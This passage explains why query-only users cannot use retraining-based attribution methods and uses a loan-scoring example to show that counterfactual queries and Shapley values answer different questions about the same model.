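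Someone who can only query a model can't use PEAR, which requires retraining the model and computing gradients through it. Nor can they use the method in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), which regularises text models to make their internal representations less entangled and so improve agreement. A developer can train a model this way before releasing it, but such training can't settle a disagreement about a model already in use.

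### Two questions about one loan

Someone who can only query a model can still choose an attribution method based on the question they want answered. Choosing by faithfulness score instead requires choosing a faithfulness test, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that this choice is not neutral.

Suppose f scores loan applications and the bank approves any application that scores above 0.5. The features record whether the applicant has a salaried job (x1), a guarantor (x2) and an existing account (x3). One applicant has all three and scores 1.3. The guarantor may withdraw, and the applicant wants to know whether the bank would still approve the loan. A bank analyst wants to divide the score among the three features for a report.

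| Question | What to compute | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the loan survive without the guarantor? | score at (1, 0, 1) | yes, the score stays at 1.3 |
| Would it survive without the guarantor and the job? | score at (0, 0, 1) | no, the score falls to 0.3 |
| How much did each feature contribute? | Shapley values from all eight masks | 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 |

The applicant needs to query the model once for each change they are considering. From the guarantor's Shapley value of 0.5, they would wrongly conclude that losing the guarantor lowers the score. The analyst needs Shapley values, because occlusion would leave 1.0 of the 1.3 unassigned. The analyst also has to report the baseline, because a different baseline would change the shares.
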